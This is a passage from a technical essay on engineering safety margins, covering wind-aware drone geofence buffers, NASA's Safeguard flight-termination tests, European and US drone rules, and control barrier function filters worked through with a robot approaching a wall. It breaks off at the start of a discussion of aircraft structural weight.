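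A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn back. Stevens and Atkins, in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, use the braking formula v²/2a for drones that can hover, and the turning radius V/ω for those that can't, where V is the speed through the air and ω the turning rate. With a tailwind of speed W, the distance that a fixed-wing drone advances during the turn is

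d = (V/ω)·√(1 − W²/V²) + (W/ω)·arccos(−W/V)

At 15 metres per second and a turn rate of half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second, the drone advances 30 metres in still air before it stops moving in its original direction. A tailwind of 5 metres per second raises this to 47 metres, because the wind carries the drone forward while it turns and it must turn through more than 90 degrees to stop advancing. A headwind of the same strength reduces the distance to 16 metres. Stevens and Atkins therefore combine a uniform buffer on every side with a directional buffer on the downwind side only.

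A buffered line is hard to draw when the fence has an irregular shape, because moving every edge of a keep-in polygon inwards can make short edges vanish and the new line cross itself. Stevens and Atkins propose an algorithm that first removes troublesome corners, always in a way that restricts the drone further, and then checks that every point of the new line is far enough from the old one. Sometimes no valid line exists, and somebody has to redraw the fence or choose another buffer. In a field 50 metres square, a 24-metre buffer leaves the drone an area two metres square.

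### Warning first, then taking control

Stevens and Atkins give each geofence at least two extra layers. The drone reaches the warning layer first, where its pilot or autopilot can correct the course. At the override layer, separate geofence software takes control and stops the drone or turns it back. If the drone still crosses the original fence, an emergency flight planner takes over.

The formulas above give the distance for the override layer. The warning layer has to be further from the fence, but Stevens and Atkins don't calculate how much further, since that would take experiments with human pilots.

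A geofence system can limit how fast a drone approaches the fence, rather than taking over suddenly at a line. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues (2018) describe such a method in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS* and illustrate it in simulation.

### Safeguard

Many commercial drones have a built-in geofence, but it typically runs on the same processor as the autopilot and uses the same sensors, so it can fail when the autopilot does. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite the incident in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* to argue for an independent geofence.

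NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a device that is separate from the drone's autopilot and has its own navigation equipment. It predicts whether the drone is about to cross a boundary, sends a warning, and can end the flight. Safeguard is designed to be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, so that it can set limits on a complicated autopilot that would be expensive to certify.

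In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe three boundaries. The *hard boundary* is the fence. The *terminate boundary* lies at a distance ε from the fence, where ε is the furthest the drone could travel after a shutdown. The *warning boundary* lies at a distance ρε, where ρ is a number greater than 1 chosen by the operator. If ε is 20 metres and ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 30 metres from the fence and the shutdown at 20. Both distances change during the flight with the drone's speed and height.

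The device has to work out whether a point lies inside a polygon. One of its methods is to draw a line outwards from the drone and count the edges the line crosses, since an odd number means the drone is inside. Dill and colleagues report formal proofs for many of the functions. The proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has, so NASA also tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the code and the specification disagreed, the testers checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

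In early flights, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a keep-in area while Safeguard recorded its own state but could not intervene. Young and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed detections. In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 metres per second towards a keep-out zone above a junction. The warning signal made it stop and back away. It then made two slower approaches, getting closer each time before the next warning. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warnings. Safeguard sent its terminate signal, which in this test triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

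These tests could not show how far a drone travels when it falls with its motors off, because a landing leaves them running. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, measured that distance while preparing a drone competition. The flying area was 50 metres square, and its nearest edge was about 27 metres from the outer fence. Over 48 flights totalling four hours, the team rehearsed shutdowns with an indicator light and with a dummy wire. Twice they used a small explosive cutter to sever the real power cable to the motors.

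The first of these shutdowns came during a real malfunction. The team had planned to fly a Tarot X6 drone towards the fence, but it surged upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight. It then began an emergency descent and drifted away on the wind. The pilot tried to regain control, and Safeguard cut the power before the drone reached the boundary. The second drone, a DJI S1000, flew as planned and fell into a net.

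| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at shutdown | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Speed over the ground | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Estimated wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Horizontal distance during the fall | about 18 m | about 15 m |
| Excess over a calculation without air | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

(The impact destroyed the last part of the Tarot's record, so Geuther and colleagues extended its path to the ground and checked the result against photographs.)

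Both drones travelled further than a calculation that ignores air would predict. Stevens and Atkins can leave air resistance out of their braking formula because it shortens the stop, so the simplification is cautious. For a falling drone, the same omission can use up the margin, because air resistance prolongs the fall and gives the wind more time to carry the drone. The S1000 took about 3 seconds to fall instead of 2.4, and the wind carried it throughout.

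Geuther and colleagues attributed the excess mainly to wind, which added an average of 0.57 metres per knot during a fall from 30 metres. At the competition's wind limit of 15 knots, wind would add 8.6 metres to the 12.4 metres for the fall itself, so the drone would land about 21 metres away. A different prediction tool gave 20 metres for the Tarot and 18 for the S1000. When the team varied wind and drag at random in that tool, the greatest distance was 22.5 metres. They chose a fixed allowance of 10 metres for wind and other aerodynamic effects, which they called conservative.

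That is true for the average figure of 8.6 metres. For the worst simulated fall, the fall itself and the 10 metres together are about 10 centimetres short. Safeguard has other terms that add margin, including one for navigation error and one for a burst of acceleration at the moment of shutdown, which adds about 3 metres at the recommended setting. But the allowance is extrapolated from two falls in light winds to a wind about twice as strong. This is good evidence that a small drone at this height and speed needs about 20 metres, but it only weakly supports a more exact figure. Geuther and colleagues recommended more flights with the final settings, but the competition was postponed.

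They also found that they had been using the wrong setting to allow for wind in the early flights, when they raised the acceleration figures. Afterwards they gave wind its own allowance and used the acceleration figures only for unexpected acceleration, much as the Eurocodes give snow and self-weight separate factors. A separate allowance is easier to correct when new measurements come in, and nobody can mistake it for spare margin.

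The position term also depends on installation. In the tests, moving the satellite antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck reduced the position error several-fold. If either of Safeguard's satellite sources fails, or the two differ too much, the device ends the flight because it can no longer calculate how much of the buffer is left. Cutting the power is acceptable over an empty field, but Dill and colleagues note that operators may need something more elaborate over people, such as a parachute.

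### Physical models and statistical buffers

The calculations so far start from speed, height and braking. A traffic manager separating hundreds of drones would like to do the same for each one, but manufacturers may not disclose how their control systems work, and there are too many types to model individually. D'Souza, Ishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Feasibility of Varying Geo-Fence Around an Unmanned Aircraft Operation*, tried two simple models that need little data about the vehicle.

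One model combined basic performance figures with wind data from a weather model and a wind sensor. It gave a first estimate of the right buffer size but was not accurate enough to schedule drones efficiently. The other model simulated airflow around a single building and used a simplified control system for the drone, which failed to reproduce how drones behave across much of the range of wind disturbances. A simple formula can describe how a buffer should grow with speed, but neither model could predict accurately enough how a particular drone copes with gusts in a city.

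A statistical buffer is based on how far drones actually stray. Stevens and Atkins cite an earlier analysis of tracking errors, which concluded that 15 metres horizontally and 5 metres vertically around a planned route would be enough for a multi-rotor drone. *Risk-Based Dynamic Anisotropic Operational Safety Bound for Rotary UAV Traffic Control* proposes a buffer whose shape depends on the drone's heading, and uses probability distributions to model quantities such as satellite positioning error.

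*Confidence-Based Buffer for Strategic Deconfliction with Probabilistic Operational Intent*, a NASA study by De Alvear Cardenas, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), uses buffers to separate drones from one another. The operator provides an ellipse that should contain the drone 95% of the time. The method enlarges this ellipse to whatever confidence level the traffic manager wants, then schedules flights so that the ellipses of different drones never overlap.

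If position errors follow a normal distribution in two dimensions, the ellipse that contains a share p of them extends √(−2 ln(1 − p)) standard deviations from its centre. For a 95% ellipse that reaches 10 metres in some direction, the results are:

| Confidence | Standard deviations | Reach of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.45 | 10.0 m |
| 99% | 3.03 | 12.4 m |
| 99.9% | 3.72 | 15.2 m |
| 99.99% | 4.29 | 17.5 m |
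| 99.999% | 4.80 | 19.6 m |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% adds about 5 metres to the buffer. Raising it by another tenth of a percentage point, or slightly less, adds more than 4 metres. De Alvear Cardenas and colleagues likewise found that the buffer grew most beyond 99.9%. They simulated parcel deliveries on four route networks across the San Francisco area and measured collisions per flight hour and delays on the ground. Networks with more crossings did worse on both. Using ellipses instead of the usual rectangular blocks gave more accurate estimates of the time between drones at a crossing, so drones could safely pass closer together. The researchers conclude that the confidence level is a good way to control the buffer's size.

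The difficulty is the same as with the strength of timber. An operator can check a 95% ellipse with a few hundred position readings, but hardly anyone can check a 99.999% one. Suppose one reading in a thousand comes from a street where reflected signals triple the usual spread of errors. The share of readings outside the 95% ellipse barely changes, from 5% to 5.07%, so the operator's data would look normal. But the share outside the 99.999% ellipse rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 29 in 100,000, so the buffer would fail about thirty times as often as specified.

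Statistics work well for errors that recur on every flight, such as the 3 metres of position error in the worked example. They are less useful for a motor failure, which may not appear in the data at all, but a physical model can estimate its consequences. Geuther and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used a formula for the fall and measurements for the wind, and tested the total with random variation.

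### Contingency volumes and ground risk buffers

European regulators use a similar arrangement of layers in their guidance. Operators whose flights are too risky for the basic rules, but don't need the full certification of an airliner, can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current version, 2.5, appears in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

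The drone normally flies in the *flight geography*. The *contingency volume* surrounds the flight geography, and a drone that enters it is in an abnormal situation, so the crew must bring it back or land it safely. The *ground risk buffer* is a strip of ground around the contingency volume's footprint, within which a drone that has left the volume should end its flight. EASA's definitions don't specify distances. The contingency volume must suit the crew's procedures and include margins for system and operational errors, and the ground risk buffer depends on how the drone flies and how strictly the operator must contain it.

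National authorities fill in the detail. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, lists the errors to include: navigation accuracy, the drone's failure to follow its path exactly, map errors and delays. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* has formulas that it credits to a guide from the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt, Germany's civil aviation authority. For the width of the contingency volume it uses

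S_CV = S_GPS + S_POS + S_K + v₀·t + v₀²/(2g·tan φ)

The first three terms cover satellite positioning, position-holding and the map. The fourth is reaction distance, and the last is braking distance again, with the deceleration written as g·tan φ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and φ is the angle at which the drone leans back to brake. The drone in the worked example brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which corresponds to leaning back 27 degrees. With another 3 metres for position-holding, its contingency volume would be 27 metres wide. If it could lean back 45 degrees, 22 metres would be enough. The height of the volume has similar terms for altitude error, reaction and the manoeuvre. Germany also provides an official online planner. According to dipul's *Volume planner instructions*, applicants for this kind of authorisation must include a ground risk buffer.

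For the ground risk buffer, Traficom describes a minimum "1:1 rule", in wording that goes back to an earlier edition of the SORA. The strip must be at least as wide as the drone is high. A physical estimate would multiply the drone's speed by the time it takes to fall from height h:

S = v·√(2h/g)

For a drone flying at 10 metres per second and a height of 120 metres, the 1:1 rule gives a buffer of 120 metres, but the drone would travel only about 49 metres horizontally as it fell. At 20 metres per second and a height of 30 metres, it would travel the same distance, but the buffer would be only 30 metres. The rule therefore leaves ample room for slow drones flying high but too little for fast ones flying low. Given Geuther's measurements, an operator should add a margin for wind in either case. In the UK, the CAA requires operators to explain how they calculated the buffer and refers them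 to the JARUS guidelines.

A wider buffer can also lead to stricter requirements, because EASA includes the ground risk buffer in the area whose population determines the drone's risk class. An operator who widens the buffer may, for example, bring a village into that area. EASA's guidance also warns operators against adding airspace they don't intend to use just to change which ground counts as adjacent.

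In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 bars most commercial drones from flying beyond the pilot's visual line of sight without an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights of this kind. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

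The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to these drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public consultation on this requirement. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for the final rule, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under government review.

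## Margins in control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits how fast a system may approach a boundary, and the limit tightens as the boundary gets closer. A geofence's override layer, by contrast, acts only once the drone reaches it. Engineers have applied control barrier functions to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots. The theory specifies what a margin guarantees and under which assumptions.

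### The barrier condition

Let x be the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a robot. The designer chooses a smooth function h(x) that is positive for acceptable states, negative for unacceptable ones and zero on the boundary between them. The *safe set* consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0. In this theory, a system is safe if it can never leave the set once it starts inside.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays in the safe set if, and only if, h is not falling at any point on the boundary. This tells a controller nothing about how to behave before it gets there. Some earlier methods filled the gap by forbidding h to fall anywhere, but a robot under that rule could never move closer to a wall at all. The modern condition is milder:

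ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, with k positive. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the set but not at all on the boundary, where α(h) is zero. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve h(0)·e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Outside the set, α(h) is negative and the condition requires h to rise, so a system that noise has pushed over the boundary moves back toward the set.

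For a system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the rate of change is

ḣ = L_f h + L_g h · u

L_f h is the rate at which h would change if the controller did nothing, and L_g h measures how strongly the action affects that rate. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies the condition. This requirement is weak, because if the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the system inside it, Ames and colleagues report that h satisfies the condition for some choice of α.

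Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at x = 10 metres, and its motors set its velocity u directly. The designer chooses h = 10 − x and α(h) = h per second. Since h falls at rate u, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. The robot may travel at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall, but only 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away.

The robot already has an ordinary controller, which wants to drive at 1 metre per second and knows nothing about walls. A *safety filter* sits between this controller and the motors. At every moment it picks the allowed action nearest to the one the controller wanted:

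u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_wanted‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

With one motor, this means taking the lower of 1 and 10 − x. The filter changes nothing for the first 9 metres. After that the robot slows down, and the gap shrinks to 37 centimetres in one second and 5 centimetres in three. With many motors, the filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to control a moving machine. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses the same filter with the same linear α.

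The number k determines how early the filter intervenes. With k = 2, the robot keeps its full speed until it is half a metre from the wall, but must then brake at 2 metres per second squared instead of 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar setting to an older family of filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the set.

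### A disturbance, a misplaced wall and a wrong position

Now suppose the floor slopes slightly, or the wheels slip, so that the robot's velocity is u + d, where the disturbance d can be anything up to 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The filter still allows a speed of 10 − x. If the disturbance is a steady 0.2 metres per second forwards, the robot moves at 10 − x + 0.2, heads for a point 0.2 metres past the wall, and hits the wall at 0.2 metres per second.

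Subtracting 0.2 metres per second from the allowed speed prevents this. The table shows where the robot ends up, or would end up if the wall were not in the way.

| Allowed speed | Worst disturbance | Calm | Disturbance pushing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − x | 10.2 m | 10.0 m | 9.8 m |
| 10 − x − 0.2 | 10.0 m | 9.8 m | 9.6 m |

In calm conditions the robot now stops 0.2 metres short. The designer specified the margin as a speed, and α converts it into a distance of 0.2/k metres. With k = 2, the robot would stop 0.1 metres short.

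The map may also be wrong about the wall by up to 0.1 metres, and the robot may be wrong about its own position by up to 0.05 metres. In the worst case the wall stands at 9.9 metres and the robot is 0.05 metres further forward than it believes. Writing x̂ for the position the robot believes it has, the filter must use

u ≤ (10 − 0.1 − 0.05 − x̂) − 0.2 = 9.65 − x̂

If every error is at its maximum in the unsafe direction, the robot comes right up to the wall but does not cross it. If every error is zero, it stops 0.35 metres short, and if every error is at its maximum in the safe direction, it stops 0.7 metres short.

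The terms add up like those in the drone's buffer, but different changes reduce them. Doubling k halves the disturbance term and leaves the other two unchanged, so the total falls from 0.35 to 0.25 metres. A range sensor that measured the gap directly would replace the map and position errors with a single error of its own.

### Withstanding a disturbance or limiting the violation

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) describes earlier work in which small sensing errors made vehicles cross the edges of narrow lanes and delays made robots collide. Engineers usually worked around these problems by adding a buffer to the barrier function, but they had no method for estimating how large it should be.

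Two methods have since developed. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, follow the stricter one, a *robust* barrier. Its condition is that in every safe state there is an action u such that

ḣ(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h) for every disturbance d within the bound

The system is guaranteed never to leave the original safe set as long as the disturbance stays within the bound. There are infinitely many possible disturbances, but the filter only needs to check the one that lowers h fastest. For the robot, that is a forward push of 0.2 metres per second, and the condition gives the subtraction already described.

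*Input-to-state safety* accepts a small violation and puts a limit on it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) contains an early version, in which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed copy of the safe set. In the form given by Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, the filter enforces

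L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε₀

where the designer chooses the positive number ε₀, and a smaller ε₀ means a larger margin. To see what this buys, write y for the size of L_g h and δ for the largest disturbance. The disturbance can lower ḣ by at most yδ, while the new term raises it by y²/ε₀. Whatever the value of y, the difference y²/ε₀ − yδ is never below −ε₀δ²/4. When α(h) = h, the system therefore never goes further outside than h = −ε₀δ²/4.

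For the robot, y is 1 and δ is 0.2, so the filter subtracts 1/ε₀ from the allowed speed and guarantees a violation of at most 0.01ε₀ metres.

| ε₀ | Speed subtracted | Guaranteed limit on the violation | Actual worst violation | Gap left in calm conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.15 m | 0.05 m |
| 10 | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 5 | 0.20 m/s | 0.05 m | none | 0.20 m |
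| 2 | 0.50 m/s | 0.02 m | none | 0.50 m |

With ε₀ = 5, the filter is identical to the robust one and the robot never passes the wall, but the general formula still allows a violation of 5 centimetres because it has to hold for any y. Alan and colleagues also note that a designer can shrink the safe set first, so that the enlarged version fits inside the original. Taking ε₀ = 10 and moving the assumed wall to 9.9 metres gives u ≤ 9.8 − x, the same rule that the other two methods give in this simple case.

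Designers need a bound on the disturbance before they can build a robust filter, and the filter's guarantee fails if the bound is wrong. An input-to-state filter needs the bound only to calculate how large a violation could be, so an engineer can redo the calculation when new measurements arrive. Freire and colleagues observe that input-to-state safety is generally less conservative, but that even small violations may be unacceptable in some systems. A lane-keeping system with half a metre of hard shoulder beyond the painted line can tolerate a limited violation, but a robot arm working next to a person's head probably can't, unless the designer has already moved the boundary further from the person.

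The robot without any added term overshoots by only 0.2 metres, but other systems do much worse. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where x must stay at or below 2. Without a disturbance, a controller that does nothing is safe because x decays by itself. But if x starts at 2, a constant disturbance of 1 in the input makes it grow without limit, since the disturbance's effect increases with x². Their modified controller, u = −x², makes the correction grow in the same way and limits the violation to a quarter of the disturbance squared.

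### Margins that shrink away from the boundary

A fixed ε₀ slows the robot by the same amount whether it is 10 centimetres or 8 metres from the wall, although the disturbance is only dangerous nearby. The *tunable* version by Alan and colleagues lets the margin depend on h, typically through

ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh)

A larger λ makes the added term fade faster with distance. For the robot with ε₀ = 5 and λ = 5 per metre, the filter subtracts 0.2 metres per second at the wall and almost nothing a metre away. In calm conditions the robot now stops 11 centimetres short instead of 20, and the worst disturbance still can't push it past the wall. However, the commanded speed at the wall changes twice as steeply with position as before, which requires more of the motors and amplifies noise in the position readings.

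Alan and colleagues tested the idea on a detailed simulation of a heavy truck following another vehicle, using recorded data from an emergency stop in city traffic. The vehicle ahead braked from 15 metres per second to a standstill, at up to 8 metres per second squared. The barrier function required a gap that depended on both speeds, about 21 metres when both vehicles were travelling at 15 metres per second. (The three-second rule would require 45, but the truck also received the other vehicle's acceleration by radio.)

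With no added term, the truck avoided a crash but came closer than the required gap. A fixed margin with ε₀ = 2.5 was still too weak to prevent this. With ε₀ = 1.5, the truck kept the required gap, but during steady driving it stayed so far back that other drivers would probably have cut in. The tunable version kept the required gap during the emergency stop without leaving a large one the rest of the time. The researchers chose its two settings for this truck and showed one braking event, so the result shows that a good setting exists but is weaker evidence of how easily an engineer could find one for another vehicle.

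### When the robot misjudges its own state

A filter that works from a wrong position calculates the wrong h. Earlier *measurement-robust* barriers dealt with this by assuming a known bound on the error and strengthening the condition to match. If the error is too large, no such barrier exists. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose an added term with two parts:

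L_f h + L_g h · u + α(h) ≥ γ₁y + γ₂y²

where y is again the size of L_g h. The linear part keeps the system inside the original safe set for disturbances up to γ₁. The squared part limits the violation for larger ones, to (d − γ₁)²/4γ₂ when α(h) = h. With γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1, the robot gives up 0.3 metres per second. In return, the formula guarantees no violation for disturbances up to 0.2 metres per second, and at most 0.1 metres for a disturbance of 0.4. Input-to-state safety uses only the squared part, and so in general cannot guarantee the original set even against a tiny disturbance.

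An error in a robot's estimated position acts like a disturbance. If the estimate puts the robot 5 centimetres further from the wall than it is, the controller will set a speed that is 5 centimetres per second too high, which has the same effect as a small forward push. The effect of a state error therefore depends on how sharply the controller reacts to the state.

This leads to an exception to the monotonicity assumption. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ always strengthens the guarantee against disturbances in the motors, but it helps against errors in the estimated state only up to a point. Very large values make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimate. The same position error then produces a larger error in the command, so the filter tolerates less estimation error than it did with a smaller margin. Nanayakkara and colleagues advise starting with small values and increasing them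 gradually.

The researchers simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor with walls 1 metre on either side of the centre line. The robot's ordinary controller followed a path that swung out to 2 metres, and the researchers distorted the state estimate so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. A standard barrier function failed with an error of 0.1. The input-to-state version let the robot go less far outside the corridor, but it also failed at errors of 0.1 and above. Versions with both parts kept the robot in the corridor until the error passed a threshold.

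When the term was too large, the robot did not follow its path at all. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, it stayed close to the middle of the corridor. In a second simulation, of a Segway that had to stay nearly upright, the standard barrier failed with an error of 0.2, but the barrier with both parts did not.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also compared their method with an older one, a measurement-robust barrier, on a one-variable system that started slightly outside the safe set. When the error exceeded a certain size, the state grew without limit under the older method but stayed bounded under the new one. This is an advantage when a system is already outside the safe set, although the older method came with no guarantee for that case. They also count it as a strength that the designer can build the filter without knowing how large the errors are. This is convenient, but a designer who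 doesn't know this also doesn't know whether the guarantee covers the original safe set or an enlarged one.

### Finding a suitable function

A suitable h is easy to write down for a wall, but can be very hard to find for a machine with many joints and limited motors. The lack of a general method for finding one is one of the main drawbacks of robust barriers. Freire and colleagues construct h from a *dynamic safety margin*. They start with a backup controller that can steer the system towards a chosen resting point, and measure how much clearance the system would have on the way there. As long as the clearance stays positive under every allowed disturbance, the system can move safely towards that point. The filter can move the resting point as well as change the action.

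The clearance can be calculated in two ways. The *Lyapunov* version defines a region around the resting point that the system cannot leave despite the disturbances, and requires the whole region to fit inside the limits. The *trajectory* version predicts the path to the resting point and surrounds that path with a tube wide enough to contain every disturbed path.

Their first simulation resembles the wall example, but the motors control acceleration. An object on a line had to stay within 0.8 metres of the centre and below 1.5 metres per second, while its ordinary controller tried to move it 1 metre from the centre. The motors could supply 20 metres per second squared, and disturbances reached 2. A non-robust filter responded fastest but slightly exceeded the limits, and at times it had no permitted action, so the researchers had to let it relax its constraints. Both robust filters stayed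 within every limit, though the Lyapunov version responded more slowly. The trajectory version was nearly as quick as the non-robust filter but came to rest further from the limit, because its tube was wider than necessary in that direction.

In the second simulation, a pendulum balanced upright had to stay within 12 degrees of vertical while its target switched between 10 degrees on one side and 10 on the other. The non-robust filter worked well for about 6.5 seconds, until the disturbances left it with no permitted action and the pendulum went outside its limits. Both robust filters kept the pendulum within them. A missing margin can therefore go unnoticed for a while and then cause more than a slight overshoot. In both simulations the disturbances stayed within the bounds that the robust filters assumed, so the results illustrate the guarantee but don't test what happens when disturbances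 exceed those bounds.

### Real machines and learned margins

The clearest hardware evidence comes from a full-size truck. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) designed a filter for a heavy tractor unit without a trailer. The filter was safe in simulation, but on the real truck the same design broke the safety limit and ended in a collision. The simple model had left out the brakes' complicated behaviour, so the truck did not decelerate as commanded. The researchers measured the difference between commanded and actual deceleration, treated it as a disturbance and added an input-to-state term. With that term, the truck braked early and hard enough to keep a safe distance.

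Here the engineers sized the margin from data, much as the Safeguard team did for wind. Their measurements, like the two drone falls, are weaker evidence for the worst case, such as a wet road with worn brakes.

Researchers are applying the same theory to more complicated machines. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) enlarges the safe set to allow for disturbances in a humanoid robot's motors. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) starts from the problem that, as with the truck, effects missing from the model may break a standard barrier's guarantee.

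Machine learning can also supply the barrier function itself. Freire and colleagues note that learned functions have worked well in practice for quite general systems, but usually lack formal guarantees and allow mild violations. Wabersich and colleagues use learning only to approximate a mathematically defined filter, for computers too slow to run the exact version. The safety guarantee applies only to the exact version, so an engineer who uses the approximation needs a further margin for its errors and would have to establish the size of that margin separately.

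### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs are sound mathematics, and each of them begins with assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

The margin reserved for the disturbance is fully available only if the model is right. Suppose the robot's motors respond with a time constant of half a second, but the designer assumed they respond at once. In calm conditions and with no added term, a robot arriving at 1 metre per second would overshoot the wall's position by about 7 centimetres. Subtracting 0.2 metres per second would hide the mistake, because the robot would then go only slightly beyond 9.8 metres. But on a day with the full disturbance, it would hit the wall because the delay would have used up the margin, as an analyst's error can use up a safety factor.

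The margin is guaranteed to work only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bound. If the margin allows for 0.2 metres per second and the real disturbance reaches 0.3, the robot heads for a point 0.1 metres past the wall.

The system also needs enough *control authority*, meaning that its motors or brakes must be strong enough to carry out what the condition demands. At the wall, the robust filter tells the robot to reverse at 0.2 metres per second to cancel the disturbance. If the robot can't reverse, no filter can hold it there. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, show that a margin can itself create this problem. Too small an ε demands so much that no action within the motors' limits satisfies the condition. For the wall example, their minimum is

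ε(h) ≥ 1/(h + r)

where r is the robot's top speed in reverse. (Two margins that face each other across a narrow corridor can likewise rule out every action.)

Li and colleagues simulated a car following another that braked from 15 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared. The following car could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and faced a disturbance of 1.2. An earlier hand-tuned filter, whose added term was about eleven times as strong at the boundary as theirs, sometimes commanded more than the car could deliver. Capping its commands kept them within the limits, but the car followed at a much larger distance and adjusted its speed slowly. Li and colleagues instead calculated settings that respected the limits from the start. Of the four filters they compared, theirs kept the smallest gap, and the cars did not collide.

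The check for compatible settings covers only the original safe set, which may not be enough. A robot that can reverse at up to 0.1 metres per second passes the check with ε = 10, because the condition requires exactly that speed at the wall. But a steady push of 0.2 metres per second would carry the robot forward at 0.1 metres per second even in full reverse, past the wall and past any limit on the violation. A filter that allows small violations therefore also needs enough control authority just outside the safe set. The car simulation avoids this problem because the brakes are five times as strong as the disturbance.

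Finally, h has to suit the machine and describe the real boundary. If the robot's motors control acceleration, h = 10 − x no longer works, because the command does not immediately affect how fast h changes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a filter cannot enforce the condition where L_g h is zero, however strong the motors are. A robot at 9 metres moving towards the wall at 2 metres per second has a positive h, but if it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop and will hit it. The designer has to include the braking distance, for example with h = 10 − x − v²/2a for a robot approaching the wall at speed v with maximum braking a. The same braking term appears in the drone's buffer.

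Less obvious mistakes are possible too. Alan and colleagues (2022) define a safe set for a balanced pendulum as an ellipse whose equation includes a term linking angle and angular velocity. Without that term, the set is still an ellipse, but the barrier condition fails at some states on its edge.

A barrier function can pass every mathematical test and still describe the wrong safe set. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines safety relative to a safe set that the user supplies, and the proofs take that set as given. Someone can check h for a wall with a tape measure, but no one can make a comparable check of the barrier functions proposed for language models. Even after the wall has been measured, a robot with h = 10 − x and a margin of 0.35 metres will drive into a glass door left open at 9.5 metres while satisfying the barrier condition at every moment.

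## What margins cost and how large they should be

In calm conditions, the robot with the 0.35-metre margin never reaches the last 0.35 metres of floor in front of the wall. Engineers use the term *conservatism* for the performance a system loses because its margin is larger than the actual conditions require. An oversized margin makes an aircraft heavier, adds steel to a building, reduces the airspace a drone can use and makes a robot take longer to do its work.

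### Weight

Zipay and colleagues estimate how the structural weight of an aircraft depends on its safety factor n:

weight with factor n / weight with factor 1.5 = (n / 1.5)^0.604

A factor of 1.4 therefore saves about 4% of structural weight, and a factor of 1.25 saves about 10.5%. The exponent comes from a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, so it is only a rough guide to a modern composite wing. The formula applies only to materials whose breaking strength is less than 1.5 times their yield strength. In other materials, the rule against permanent deformation at limit load determines how thick a part must be, so lowering the factor against breaking does not save weight.

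The risk rises faster than the weight falls. The table uses the same simple model as before, with limit load three standard deviations out.

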